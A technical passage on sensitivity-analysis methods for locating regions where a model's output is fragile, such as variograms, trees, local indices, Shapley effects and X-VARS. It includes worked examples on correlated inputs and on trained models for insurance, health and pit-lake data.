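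Barton, in *Response Grid Plots for Model-Agnostic Explainable AI*, plots the output itself by running the model on every combination of a few levels of each factor and drawing a disc at each grid point whose area represents the output. He argues that methods based on the separate effects of factors and their interactions are adequate for a well-behaved surface but fail when it has local anomalies. In one example, a neural network trained on 986 records to predict medical insurance premiums, the plot showed that some predicted premiums were negative, which an earlier Shapley-based analysis had not revealed. These predictions were for young people with a transplant and several operations. The data contained only one 18-year-old with a transplant, and nobody under 49 with that many operations. Barton found that these grid points were slightly further from the data than the others, but he did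 not consider this conclusive.

A grid of outputs is a poor way to measure roughness. Barton describes a sudden jump in the predicted premium at age 30, but the grid only included ages 18, 30, 42, 54 and 66, so we cannot tell from the plot whether the premium jumped or rose steadily over twelve years. Changing each person's age by one year would show which occurred.

### Variograms within windows

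With many factors, a scatter of individual points can be hard to read, so the analyst can divide the range of one factor into windows and average $r$ over the sampled inputs in each. With ten equal windows along $x_1$, the variogram of $x_2$ at a lag of 0.05 is zero in the first nine windows and 0.01 in the last. With four windows, it is 0.004 in the last, because more than half of that window is smooth. With ten windows along $x_2$ instead, it would be 0.001 in every window.

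Geostatisticians have a version of this for data at scattered places. Serrano, Girault and Ortega (2018), in *Graph Variogram*, describe it for networks of sensors. Around a centre $c$, they take all pairs of sensors that are about $h$ apart and both within a radius $\rho$ of $c$. With the factor of one half included, the local variogram is

$$\hat\gamma(h;c) = \frac{1}{2\,|N_\rho(h;c)|}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,N_\rho(h;c)} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

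where $N_\rho(h;c)$ is the set of those pairs and $z_i$ is the reading at sensor $i$. A more general form uses weights that fade with distance from the centre, so that a pair does not drop out abruptly as the window moves. Serrano and colleagues call a signal stationary if the expected local variogram is the same at every centre. For a fragile region, the analyst is looking for the opposite, a centre where the local variogram is much higher than elsewhere. Their own experiments tested only the global variogram and left the local one for future work, so they are no evidence of how well it finds unusual regions.

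An analyst who can run the model at any input can pair each starting point in the window with a point $h$ away, rather than search for existing pairs at that distance. In the strip model, 100 starting points in the last window would estimate that window's variogram of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0007.

Windows work less well for regions that depend on several factors. Sorting the same 1,000 inputs along each of ten factors requires no new runs, but dividing all ten factors into tenths at once would produce ten billion windows, nearly all of them empty. If a model is fragile only when three factors are all in the top tenth of their ranges, the fragile region fills only 1% of the top window along any one of those factors, which dilutes the region's roughness by a factor of 100.

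### Trees and filtering

A decision tree can choose the windows automatically. The analyst fits a tree with only a few splits to predict $r$ from the factor values. At each split, the algorithm tries cutting every factor at every value and keeps the cut that most reduces the variance of $r$ within the two resulting groups. In the strip model, the first cut is at about $x_1 = 0.9$ and removes 64 per cent of the variance. Separating the individual crests and troughs would take dozens more cuts, so a small tree stops there and gives a usable rule that the mean roughness is 0.01 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.9.

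The tree has to be fitted to roughness, not to the output. A tree fitted to the output of the strip model would make its first cuts near 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75 to approximate the long slope along $x_1$, and none of these is an edge of the fragile region. Trees can also change a lot with the sample. In a second example, Barton fitted trees to the output of a virus simulation using two sets of runs. Both trees split first on infectiousness, but their later splits differed, and one predicted 103,000 infections where the other predicted 225,000. An analyst should therefore refit the tree to several resamples and trust only the cuts that recur.

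In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst instead uses the tolerance to label each sampled input fragile or stable, then compares the distribution of each factor in the two sets. The difference is often measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. In the strip model, with a tolerance of 0.005, this distance is 0.96 for $x_1$, because every fragile input and very few stable ones have $x_1$ above 0.9. For $x_2$ it is only about 0.01, because the fragile inputs are spread over its whole range. Hornberger and Spear introduced this kind of comparison in 1981 as regional sensitivity analysis, which usually divides model runs by whether their outputs are acceptable. Here the inputs are divided by roughness, but the method is otherwise the same.

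Filtering one factor at a time can miss a fragile region completely. Suppose a model is fragile whenever two factors are both in the upper half of their ranges or both in the lower half. Each factor then has the same distribution in the fragile set as in the stable set, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is zero for both. A tree can also miss the region, because no first cut reduces the variance of $r$. A plot of the two factors together would show the pattern, but the analyst would need a reason to plot that pair.

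### Keeping the distribution of local indices

The methods above use absolute changes in output. Another approach calculates, at each sampled input, how much each factor contributes to the local variation relative to the others. Rakovec, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Evaluation of Local Sensitivity Analysis (DELSA), with application to hydrologic models*, define a local first-order index

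$$L_i(x) = \frac{s_i^2\,(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2\,(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2}$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of factor $i$ over its range. They estimate each derivative by changing the factor's value by 1 per cent. The indices at any one input add up to 1. Computing them at $N$ inputs takes $N(k+1)$ runs, and the analyst keeps all $N$ values for each factor.

In the strip model, the local index of $x_2$ is zero at 90 per cent of inputs, and its median inside the strip is 0.95. At about 9 per cent of inputs, $x_2$ is locally the more important factor, although its total-order index over the whole space is below 1 per cent.

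Rakovec and colleagues tested the method on a model of a draining reservoir with two parameters, one for the drainage rate and one for how sharply drainage depends on the amount of water stored. The global first-order Sobol' indices were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48, but the median local indices were 0.25 and 0.75. They attributed the difference to a minority of the parameter space, which contributed nearly all of the total variance and so largely determined the Sobol' indices. To check the local values, they divided the space into 100 cells and computed separate Sobol' indices in each. The results were similar, but computing the indices in the cells took three million model runs, while the local indices took 300.

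The second test used five river-flow models, with 11 to 14 parameters each, for a catchment in the Belgian Ardennes. The output was the error between simulated and measured flow over ten years. The delay before runoff reaches the river was the most important parameter in all five models, but for about 20 per cent of parameter sets it had no effect on the error. It was important mainly where the models fitted the measurements badly, and other parameters were more important where the fit was good. A modeller who relied on the global ranking would therefore have concentrated on a parameter that matters most in poorly fitting versions of the model.

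The local index is a relative measure, which is a weakness for finding fragile regions. A factor can have an index of 0.99 where the output hardly changes, because the other factors affect it even less. The analyst should also look at the denominator, which measures the total local variation, or replace each squared derivative with $r(x,h)/h^2$ so that the result reflects a realistic step. According to RDocumentation, the DELSA function in R plots the cumulative distribution of the index, the index against the model's output, and the index against each parameter. Only the plots against parameters show where in the input space the index is high.

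SHAP values (estimates of Shapley values for individual predictions) can also be spread over the input space in this way. *Technical note* (Yeste et al., 2026) proposes this for hydrologic models, using machine-learning models fitted to simulation runs. A referee objected that SHAP explains individual predictions and is not equivalent to a sensitivity analysis. The strip model supports both the proposal and the objection. The SHAP values of $x_2$ are on average eleven times as large inside the strip as outside, so plotting them against $x_1$ would reveal the strip. But the SHAP value of $x_2$ is zero halfway up each ripple, where the surface is steepest, because it measures how far $x_2$ moves the prediction from the average, not how fast the prediction changes.

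### Variance decomposition of the roughness

Local roughness is a function of the inputs, so an analyst can compute its Sobol' indices to find which factors determine where the model is rough. The indices of $f$ instead identify the factors that determine the output.

In the strip model, for steps of 0.05 along $x_2$, the roughness is $0.02\sin^2(20\pi x_2)$ inside the strip and zero outside. Inside the strip, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.00005. An input is in the strip with probability 0.1, and the variance of that yes-or-no variable is 0.09. The three terms of the decomposition follow:

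| Source | Calculation | Share of the variance of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | $0.09 \times 0.01^2 = 0.000009$ | 64% |
| $x_2$ alone | $0.1^2 \times 0.00005 = 0.0000005$ | 4% |
| Interaction | $0.09 \times 0.00005 = 0.0000045$ | 32% |

The model is sensitive to steps along $x_2$, but where it is sensitive depends mainly on $x_1$. The two factors interact because the exact position along a ripple matters only inside the strip.

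Total-order indices of $r$ also detect interactions that filtering misses. If a model is fragile when two factors are both high or both low, their first-order indices for $r$ are zero but their total-order indices are high, so the analyst knows to plot the two factors together.

This analysis takes about twice as many runs as an ordinary one, because each value of $r$ needs two. With ten factors and 1,000 rows, the usual Sobol' design takes 24,000 runs for roughness in one direction. Roughness is usually very skewed, so it can help, as with rare failures, to decompose an output that is 1 where $r$ exceeds the tolerance and 0 elsewhere. In the strip model, with a tolerance of 0.005, this happens to give exactly the same shares as decomposing $r$ itself.

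### Alpha-curves, from the mean slope to the steepest

For a differentiable model, there is a cheap way to check whether a factor's effect is concentrated in a few places before mapping anything. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, take the absolute partial derivative at each of $N$ inputs and average it with an adjustable exponent:

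$$M_{\alpha,i} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x^{(n)})\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

$M_{\alpha,i}$ is the mean absolute slope when $\alpha = 1$ and the square root of the derivative-based measure when $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ increases, the steepest places count for more, and in the limit only the steepest one counts. Plotting $M_{\alpha,i}$ against $\alpha$ gives the alpha-curve, which never falls. A flat curve means the surface is equally steep at every sampled input, and a curve that starts low and rises a long way means most of the slope is in a few places.

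| $\alpha$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$, ripple in the strip | $x_2$, same ripple everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Maximum | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The steepest slope is the same whether the ripple fills only the strip or the whole space, but the curve for the strip starts at a tenth of the value. Dividing a curve's first value by its last gives a lower bound on the share of sampled inputs where the factor has any effect. For the strip, this bound is 6 per cent and the true share is 10 per cent.

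Pizarroso and colleagues applied the method to a small neural network trained on house prices in California. Longitude had the highest mean slope, but latitude had the highest maximum. They suggest that a small change in latitude might separate beachfront houses from those a row behind. In a second network, which predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the patient's sex had the largest effect at $\alpha = 1$, but by $\alpha = 4$ two measures of irregular pitch had larger effects. Pizarroso and colleagues link this change to possible subtypes of the disease. Both explanations are guesses, because an alpha-curve contains no information about where the steep inputs are. Steep inputs clustered in one region would produce the same curve as scattered inputs with the same slopes. However, the analyst already has the derivative at every input, for instance from the software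 described in *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), and can easily list the steepest inputs and see what they have in common.

A very high maximum slope does not always imply a large change in output. Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate the method on

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$$

with normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean squared slope, SHAP and a permutation test all rated $X_3$ as nearly irrelevant, but its alpha-curve rose sharply above $\alpha = 4$. They conclude that changes in $X_3$ near zero cause large changes in the output. They don't, unless the changes in $X_3$ are tiny. The slope of a cube root is infinite at zero, so the maximum in the sample depends on how close the nearest input happens to be, and it would keep growing with more data. With their 50,000 inputs it would typically be about 40, or twenty times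 the slope of $X_2$. Yet a step of 0.01 in $X_3$ can change the output by at most 0.034, compared with 0.02 for the same step in $X_2$. For any step longer than about 0.022, $X_2$ always has the larger effect.

Like the derivative-based measure, alpha-curves miss jumps. In the strip model, the alpha-curve of $x_1$ is flat at 1, although the output jumps at $x_1 = 0.9$, where the ripple begins. A step of 0.05 across this edge can change the output by 0.15, and just under 2 per cent of inputs are fragile to steps of that size at a tolerance of 0.005. Pizarroso and colleagues state that the method requires a differentiable model with a numerical output. They also caution that outliers can distort the curve at high $\alpha$, and that a steep rise can come from either a curved effect of one factor or an interaction. An analyst can use the curve to decide which factors to examine, then measure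 $r$ at a realistic lag.

### The chance of missing a region

All these methods work only if some sampled inputs fall in the fragile region. Let $v$ be the region's volume, defined as the probability that a random input falls in it. Then $n$ independent inputs all miss the region with probability $(1-v)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, $n$ must be about $3/v$.

| Volume of the region | Random inputs for a 95% chance of one hit |
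|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Testing 2,995 inputs along each of ten factors takes about 33,000 runs. One hit is enough to show that a fragile input exists, but it gives little information about the region's shape. For a 95 per cent chance of at least ten hits in a region of volume 0.001, about 15,700 inputs are needed. A region's volume also shrinks quickly as it restricts more factors. A region that confines six factors to a tenth of their ranges has a volume of one in a million, and random sampling would need about three million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

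Sampling more evenly helps when a region depends on a single factor. A Latin hypercube sample divides each factor's range into as many equal intervals as there are inputs and places one input in each. With 2,000 inputs, at least one is certain to fall in any strip that covers 0.001 of one factor's range. This guarantee does not extend to regions that depend on several factors. A search that moves towards larger changes in output can find much smaller regions, but it does not give a simple estimate of how common they are.

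The lag also affects the volume, because a step with a shorter lag is less likely to cross a jump. If the jump is at a single value of a factor, a step of 0.001 is one-tenth as likely to cross it as a step of 0.01.

The analyst should test any region a method identifies on new inputs. The region will look rougher in the sample used to find it than it really is, because the tree or the analyst picked the cut where roughness looked highest. With 20 factors and ten windows along each, there are 200 averages to compare, and about ten would exceed a 5 per cent significance threshold by chance even if roughness were the same everywhere.

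To confirm a region, the analyst writes down the rule, the lag and the tolerance, then draws new inputs inside and outside it. In the strip model, 50 new inputs above $x_1 = 0.9$ would give a mean roughness of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001, far above the zero outside. The outside inputs test whether the rule has missed any fragile inputs. If none of 2,995 is fragile, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the space outside the region is fragile. The analyst can then locate the edge more precisely by bisection. Holding $x_2$ at a crest and repeatedly testing the midpoint between a stable and a fragile value of $x_1$ reduces the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.0001 in ten tests.

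## Correlated inputs, and findings from models trained on tables of data

The examples so far draw each factor independently. In a table of real data, factors are usually correlated, as height and weight are. Sobol' indices are then no longer shares of the variance that add up to the total. Variograms keep their meaning, but like any method that changes one factor at a time, they can use inputs that would rarely or never occur.

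### Height and weight

Suppose height and weight are normally distributed in a group of children, with a correlation of 0.8. Let $x_1$ be height and $x_2$ weight, both in standard deviations from the average. One model returns $x_1 + x_2$, a measure of size, and another returns $x_2 - x_1$, a measure of build.

| | Size, $x_1 + x_2$ | Build, $x_2 - x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance $V$ | 3.6 | 0.4 |
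| First-order index of each factor | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum of first-order indices | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Total-order index of each factor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of total-order indices | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With independent factors, every index in this table would be 0.5. In the size model, a child's height largely predicts their weight, so learning either factor removes 90 per cent of the variance, and the two reductions overlap. Once height is known, weight varies little, so the total-order index is only 0.1. In the build model, a tall child is usually heavy, so the two effects nearly cancel and neither factor is informative without the other.

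When factors are correlated, the gap between the two indices no longer measures interactions. It is −0.8 in the first model and 0.8 in the second, although neither model has interactions. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) traces the problem to the decomposition, which is not unique when factors are correlated. A first-order index still gives the expected reduction in variance from learning one factor's value, but the reductions for different factors cannot be added up.

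The directional variogram of each factor is $h^2/2$ in both models, whatever the correlation, because a step of $h$ in either factor always changes the output by $h$. Correlation does change whether such a step leads to a plausible child.

### Where single-factor changes lead

To estimate a total-order index, the Sobol' design replaces one child's weight with another's. A child 1.5 standard deviations above average height might then receive a weight 1.5 standard deviations below average. Each value is ordinary by itself, but only about 1 child in 77,000 has a combination that unusual, so this is an off-data input. With swapped weights, Jansen's formula also no longer estimates the total-order index. For the size model, it would give 0.28 instead of 0.1.

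We can count off-data inputs by drawing the ellipse that contains 99 per cent of real children and checking how often changing a child's weight moves the point outside it.

| Change to a real child's weight | Share of inputs outside the ellipse |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Increase of 0.1 standard deviations | 1.1% |
| Increase of 1 standard deviation | 13% |
| Swap with a random child's weight | 19% |

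This problem therefore affects local roughness at a short lag much less than it affects a Sobol' index, provided that each step starts from a real input. The lag must be shorter when the correlation is stronger. Among children of the same height, weight has a standard deviation of 0.6 in this example. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation would be 0.14, and increasing weight by 1 would nearly always move the input outside the data.

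Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how trained models behave on inputs outside the data. They studied permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's error after shuffling one column of the data. Shuffling is the same swap as in the Sobol' design, and for a model that fits perfectly, the increase in mean squared error is twice the quantity that Jansen's formula estimates. In their example of off-data inputs, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

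In their main simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten factors. Only the first two could be correlated, and they had the same weight as three of the others. With no correlation, these five factors correctly tied. With a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked the correlated pair above the other three and often above a factor whose true weight was 20 per cent higher. Linear regression kept the correct order, because a straight line continues unchanged beyond the data.

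In a corner of the input space with no training data, each tree in a random forest predicts the average of the training rows in the same box, which can come from either end of the data. When the outcome depended on $x_1$ alone, the forest's predictions correctly depended only on $x_1$ where it had data, but they also changed with $x_2$ in the empty corners. More data reduced this bias, but with strong correlation, some of it remained at 5,000 rows.

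Models that perform equally well on real data can also behave differently away from it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an experiment with classifiers that were altered only outside the data and all had test accuracies of at least 99.5 per cent. Shapley values computed by changing factors independently still differed significantly between the classifiers.

### Whether an off-data cliff matters

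Suppose a model's output drops by 1 whenever a child's standardized weight is more than 2.5 below their standardized height. If the analyst draws height and weight independently, about 4 inputs in 100 meet this condition, compared with about 4 in 100,000 real children. An analysis that ignores the correlation would therefore overstate how often this drop occurs by a factor of about 1,000.

The cliff can still cause harm. If a hospital used the model for patients whose illnesses had weakened the correlation to 0.4, about 1.1 per cent of them would be beyond the cliff, nearly 300 times the original share. A typing error or a weight in the wrong unit could also put a healthy child there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation, not interpretation. That is a good reason to leave them out when explaining ordinary predictions, but not when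 searching for failures in a system that has no check to reject them.

The analyst should record for each fragile input whether both ends of the step are plausible. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends checking which factors depend on each other before applying any method, and warns that an evenly spaced grid can produce unrealistic values even of a single factor if its distribution is skewed. With two factors, a scatterplot is enough to judge plausibility. With many factors, the analyst usually needs a second model of where the data lie. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this model needs checking too, and that an error in it could hide a real fragile region or make a sound one look fragile.

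Another option is to change the factors together. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes data whose columns come from a smaller number of hidden causes. Only changes in those causes move an input without breaking the relations between its columns. For example, a growing child gains height and weight together. If both rise by $h$, the size model's output rises by $2h$, twice as much as when either factor changes alone, and the build model's output doesn't change. Testing one factor at a time would understate the size model's response and overstate the build model's.

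### Splitting the variance with Shapley effects

One way to make the shares add up is to order the factors. If height comes first, it gets the 90 per cent of the size model's variance that it explains alone, and weight gets the remaining 10 per cent, which comes from children being heavy or light for their height. Putting weight first reverses the shares. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describe a general version of this method, the Rosenblatt transform, which turns dependent factors into independent ones and also gives results that depend on the order.

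Shapley effects average over all possible orders. Let $c(u)$ be the share of the variance that a set of factors $u$ explains, $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_u])/V$. With $d$ factors, the Shapley effect of factor $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{u \not\ni i} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[c(u\cup\{i\}) - c(u)\bigr]$$

where the sum covers every set that does not contain $i$, including the empty one. The bracket is what $i$ adds to the set, and the fraction is the probability that exactly this set precedes $i$ in a random order. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. (SHAP values average over orders in the same way.) In both the size and the build model, each factor gets 0.5.

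With independent factors, the Shapley effect is never below the first-order index or above the total-order index. Iooss and Prieur show that this ordering can fail when factors are dependent. In the size model the order is reversed, with a first-order index of 0.9, a Shapley effect of 0.5 and a total-order index of 0.1.

However, a Shapley effect can credit a factor for information the model never uses. Suppose a third model returns weight alone. If height comes first, it explains 64 per cent of the variance through its correlation with weight. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32, although changing the height never changes the output. Iooss and Prieur note that two factors which determine each other exactly have the same Shapley effect. If a model reads height in centimetres and ignores a second column in inches, the two columns would therefore receive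 equal credit. This is reasonable when explaining why predictions differ between children, but it does not help to find the input whose errors affect the predictions.

Computing Shapley effects also requires drawing some factors from their distribution given the others, and that distribution is hard to estimate from a small table. The number of ways to order the factors grows quickly, to 3.6 million for ten factors, so in practice an analyst samples a few orders at random.

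### Variograms for correlated factors and existing data

G-VARS handles correlated inputs by changing how points are sampled. The University of Saskatchewan says it uses the inverse Nataf transformation to sample from the joint and conditional distributions of correlated factors. This transformation starts with correlated normal variables and converts each to the distribution of its factor. In the example, a child 1.5 standard deviations above average height would get weights centred on 1.2 standard deviations above average, with about 95 per cent of them between 0 and 2.4. Points sampled along the weight axis would therefore no longer include impossibly light children.

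The transformation assumes that the factors depend on each other in the way correlated normal variables do. This is reasonable for height and weight, but not for a rule such as "only women can be pregnant", or for data that combine two groups of customers in which age and income are related in opposite ways. In such cases, G-VARS could still produce inputs unlike those in the data.

D-VARS estimates covariograms from any existing sample of inputs and outputs, so it requires no new model runs and adds no off-data inputs. *A Fresh Look at Variography*, which introduced the method, reports that it was efficient and robust in two hydrologic case studies, even with small samples. D-VARS could also be applied to a log of a deployed model's predictions.

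Two rows of an existing table usually differ in every factor. In a table of 1,000 rows with ten independent, uniform factors, there are nearly half a million pairs of rows, but the expected number that agree on a given nine of the factors to within a tenth of their ranges is 0.16, so most likely there is no such pair. Correlation makes close pairs more common, but a method for existing data still has to assume something about how the output behaves between the rows. If it assumes smoothness, it can miss narrow fragile regions, as an emulator can. The analyst should also use the model's predictions as the output, because with measured outcomes the result would describe the process that generated the data, including its noise, rather than the model.

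### A metamodel for observational data

Vannucci's 2026 method, MM–GSA, is for analysts who have only a table of observations. It fits a machine-learning model to the table, sets one factor to each of about a hundred typical values in turn, and averages the predictions over the observed values of the other factors. The variance of the resulting curve, divided by the variance of the predictions, estimates that factor's first-order index. The proof that the estimate converges to the true index assumes that the factors are independent.

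With correlated factors, the method pairs each typical value with all the other rows, so its average includes inputs unlike those in the data. Vannucci acknowledges that the result is no longer a share of the variance and can exceed 1. For the build model above, it would be 2.5 for each factor, compared with a true first-order index of 0.1. The index still shows how strongly the model's average prediction changes with a factor when the other factors stay fixed. For the model that returns weight alone, the index for height is correctly zero.

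One of Vannucci's simulations shows how much this depends on the fitted model. Six independent factors plus some noise determined a seventh, and the outcome was three times the seventh plus more noise. A perfect model would give the seventh factor an index of 1. The average estimates were 1.09 for neural networks, 1.05 for XGBoost (a method that adds up many small decision trees) and 0.65 for random forests. The forests could consider only two of the seven factors at each split, so they often had to use one of the first six in place of the seventh, which probably explains the low value.

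Vannucci then applied the method to systolic blood pressure in 4,178 people from NHANES, a US national health survey, using eight predictors and 100 random training-test splits. The table gives the average first-order index for four of the predictors.

| Predictor | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Body mass index | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Direct cholesterol | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
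| Hours of sleep | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Age ranked first every time, but its sensitivity index ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 depending on the type of model. The order of the inputs below age is uncertain. For the neural networks, the sensitivity indices of cholesterol, sleep and body mass index varied between splits of the data by about as much as their average values.

For random forests, sleep ranked fourth on Vannucci's second index, which is based on predictive performance, but last on TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP values for trees. Total cholesterol ranked seventh on the second index and fourth on TreeSHAP. These differences mean little, because the second index ranged only from 0.011 to 0.027 for every input except age. Vannucci draws no medical conclusions from the example.

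The choice of predictors may have reduced the problem of off-data inputs, because the table included height and body mass index but not weight. Raising height while keeping body mass index fixed implies a proportionate gain in weight, so the step leads to a taller person of similar build, whereas keeping weight fixed would lead to a thinner one.

### Models of a pit lake

The differences between model types in the blood-pressure data are an example of a wider problem, which is the main finding of *On Robustness of the Explanatory Power of Machine Learning Models* (Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues, 2025). The paper develops X-VARS, a variogram method for explaining trained models, and applies it to models that predict several measures of water quality in a pilot-scale experimental pit lake in the Athabasca oil sands region of Canada. Pit lakes form when water fills a former mine. Their physical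 and chemical processes are poorly understood, so a modeller has little basis for judging whether a trained model relies on the right inputs.

X-VARS compares a model's outputs at pairs of inputs and reports sensitivity at different scales. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, it accounts for the joint distribution of the data and examines the whole response surface, not only the area near existing data points. They used it on decision trees, neural networks and kernel methods (which predict from a new input's similarity to the training examples).

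Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues found that small design changes in some models could alter which inputs the output appeared to depend on. These changes included a different random seed, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) or division of the data. Models from different families also seemed to use different aspects of the data, although they predicted about equally well. In their 2024 preprint, the researchers had written that such changes could lead to "entirely different" interpretations. The published version drops "entirely" and limits the claim to some models, which makes it easier to defend.

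Correlation alone can produce this result. Suppose the true outcome is height plus weight, and the two have a correlation of 0.98. A model that uses both factors equally predicts the outcome perfectly, and one that uses only weight, multiplied by 1.98, still explains 99 per cent of the variance. With a little noise in the data, their test errors could be almost the same, and the random seed could determine which model training produces. But the models differ in fragility, because the second has nearly four times the local roughness of the first for steps in weight and none for steps in height.

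A sensitivity analysis of one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the lake. This matters less when the aim is to find fragile regions, because the model in use is then the subject of the analysis. But the results apply only to that model. Retraining on the same data with a new seed could move a fragile region or create one without changing the test accuracy. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend using an ensemble of models, which would reveal such differences.

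Some of the disagreement may also come from inputs far from the training data. A method that examines the whole response surface gives more weight to regions where that data did not constrain the models, and equally accurate models are most likely to differ there. Repeating the comparison using only steps that start and end near real observations would show how much disagreement remains.

### X-VARS and SHAP

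The developers of X-VARS present it as an improvement on SHAP. In 2025, Panigrahi and colleagues listed three advantages over many existing explanation methods: it handles the joint distribution of the data, it covers the whole surface, and its computational demands do not grow with the size of the data set. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad claimed "substantial gains in computational efficiency" over SHAP and more insight into non-linearity, interactions and scale, but gave no figures. Panigrahi also suggested in a tutorial notice that SHAP can mislead when data are correlated.

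No independent test of these claims seems to exist yet. The claim about scale is plausible from the definitions, since a variogram records the size of each step and a SHAP value does not. The claim about efficiency is harder to judge because SHAP is a family of algorithms. TreeSHAP is much faster on decision trees than the general versions are on arbitrary models, so the size of any advantage would depend on which version the developers used for comparison. Computing time that does not depend on the number of rows would help with very large tables.

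When inputs are correlated, SHAP can mislead someone studying the outcome even if it correctly describes how the model behaves. One of Vannucci's simulations included a factor that had no effect on the outcome but was correlated with one that did. For random forests, its TreeSHAP importance was 0.31, compared with 0.07 for pure noise, which would wrongly suggest that the factor affects the outcome. For XGBoost, the two values were 0.06 and 0.05. TreeSHAP was probably right about both models, because a random forest that often has to split on a substitute does respond to it.

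A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same trained models with a known response surface, and count the model runs each needed to find a planted dependence. It should include correlated factors and a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation. To test the methods on fragile regions, it would also have to score whether each located those regions correctly, which neither was mainly designed to do.

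### A diabetes network with half its inputs

If several columns contain nearly the same information, a model may not need all of them. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) used Sobol' indices to choose which inputs to remove from a network that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. The network had eight inputs and one hidden layer of ten units. They trained it on 500 patients and tested it on another 200.

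Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices. Miao and Matveev trained the same kind of network again using only these three inputs and insulin, leaving out the number of pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness and a score for family history.

| Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 82.5% |
| Glucose, body mass index, age and insulin | About 80% |
| The four dropped inputs only | About 69% |

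The loss of 2.5 percentage points is five more errors on 200 patients, which could be due to chance. The network trained on the other four inputs did much worse. Miao and Matveev do not report how many patients had diabetes, so it is unclear how far 69 per cent exceeds the accuracy of always predicting the more common result.

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the indices because they come from real patients. Miao and Matveev computed the indices from 65,536 quasi-random points (points spread more evenly than random ones) with SALib, a software library whose standard Sobol' design treats the factors as independent. Such a sample would include women in their early twenties with more than ten pregnancies. Three of the five patient records printed in the paper list insulin as 0, which almost certainly stands for a missing measurement, so a sample that covers the range evenly would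 also include values between 0 and the lowest real measurement, which no patient had.

The small loss of accuracy shows that a network retrained without the four inputs can predict almost as well, but the original network may still have been sensitive to them. For example, skin thickness and body mass index both reflect body fat, so the original network could have responded sharply to skin thickness in some patients even though that input added little accuracy. Removing an input guarantees that errors in it can no longer affect the prediction. The retrained network still needs its own search for fragile regions, because it may respond more steeply to the remaining inputs.

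## Images and text, where there are too many inputs to vary one at a time

Miao and Matveev could compute Sobol' indices for their diabetes network because it has only eight inputs. They considered the same analysis practically impossible for large convolutional networks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so computing a total-order index for each with $N = 1{,}000$ would take about 150 million model runs.

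Single pixels would make poor factors even if the model could be run any number of times. One pixel rarely affects a prediction alone, and its value depends strongly on its neighbours. The same pixel position can also fall on an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, so its average effect over many photographs means little. Text has similar problems. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the seventh token of one prompt is usually unrelated to the seventh token of another. Tokens also have no numerical scale, so an analyst can't increase one by 5 per cent of its range.

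Analysts therefore vary a group of inputs together as one factor, such as a square of pixels, or use the size of a controlled perturbation as the factor, such as the angle of a rotation. If $T(x,\xi)$ is the picture $x$ after a perturbation with settings $\xi$, the function under study is $f(T(x,\xi))$, and $\xi$ may contain only two or three numbers. These numbers often have natural units, such as degrees, which makes it easy to state a lag. But the analysis covers only the perturbations the analyst thought to include.

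### Sobol' attribution for a single image

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for explaining image classifiers in which the factors are groups of pixels. The method produces a heat map of the areas that matter most for one prediction.

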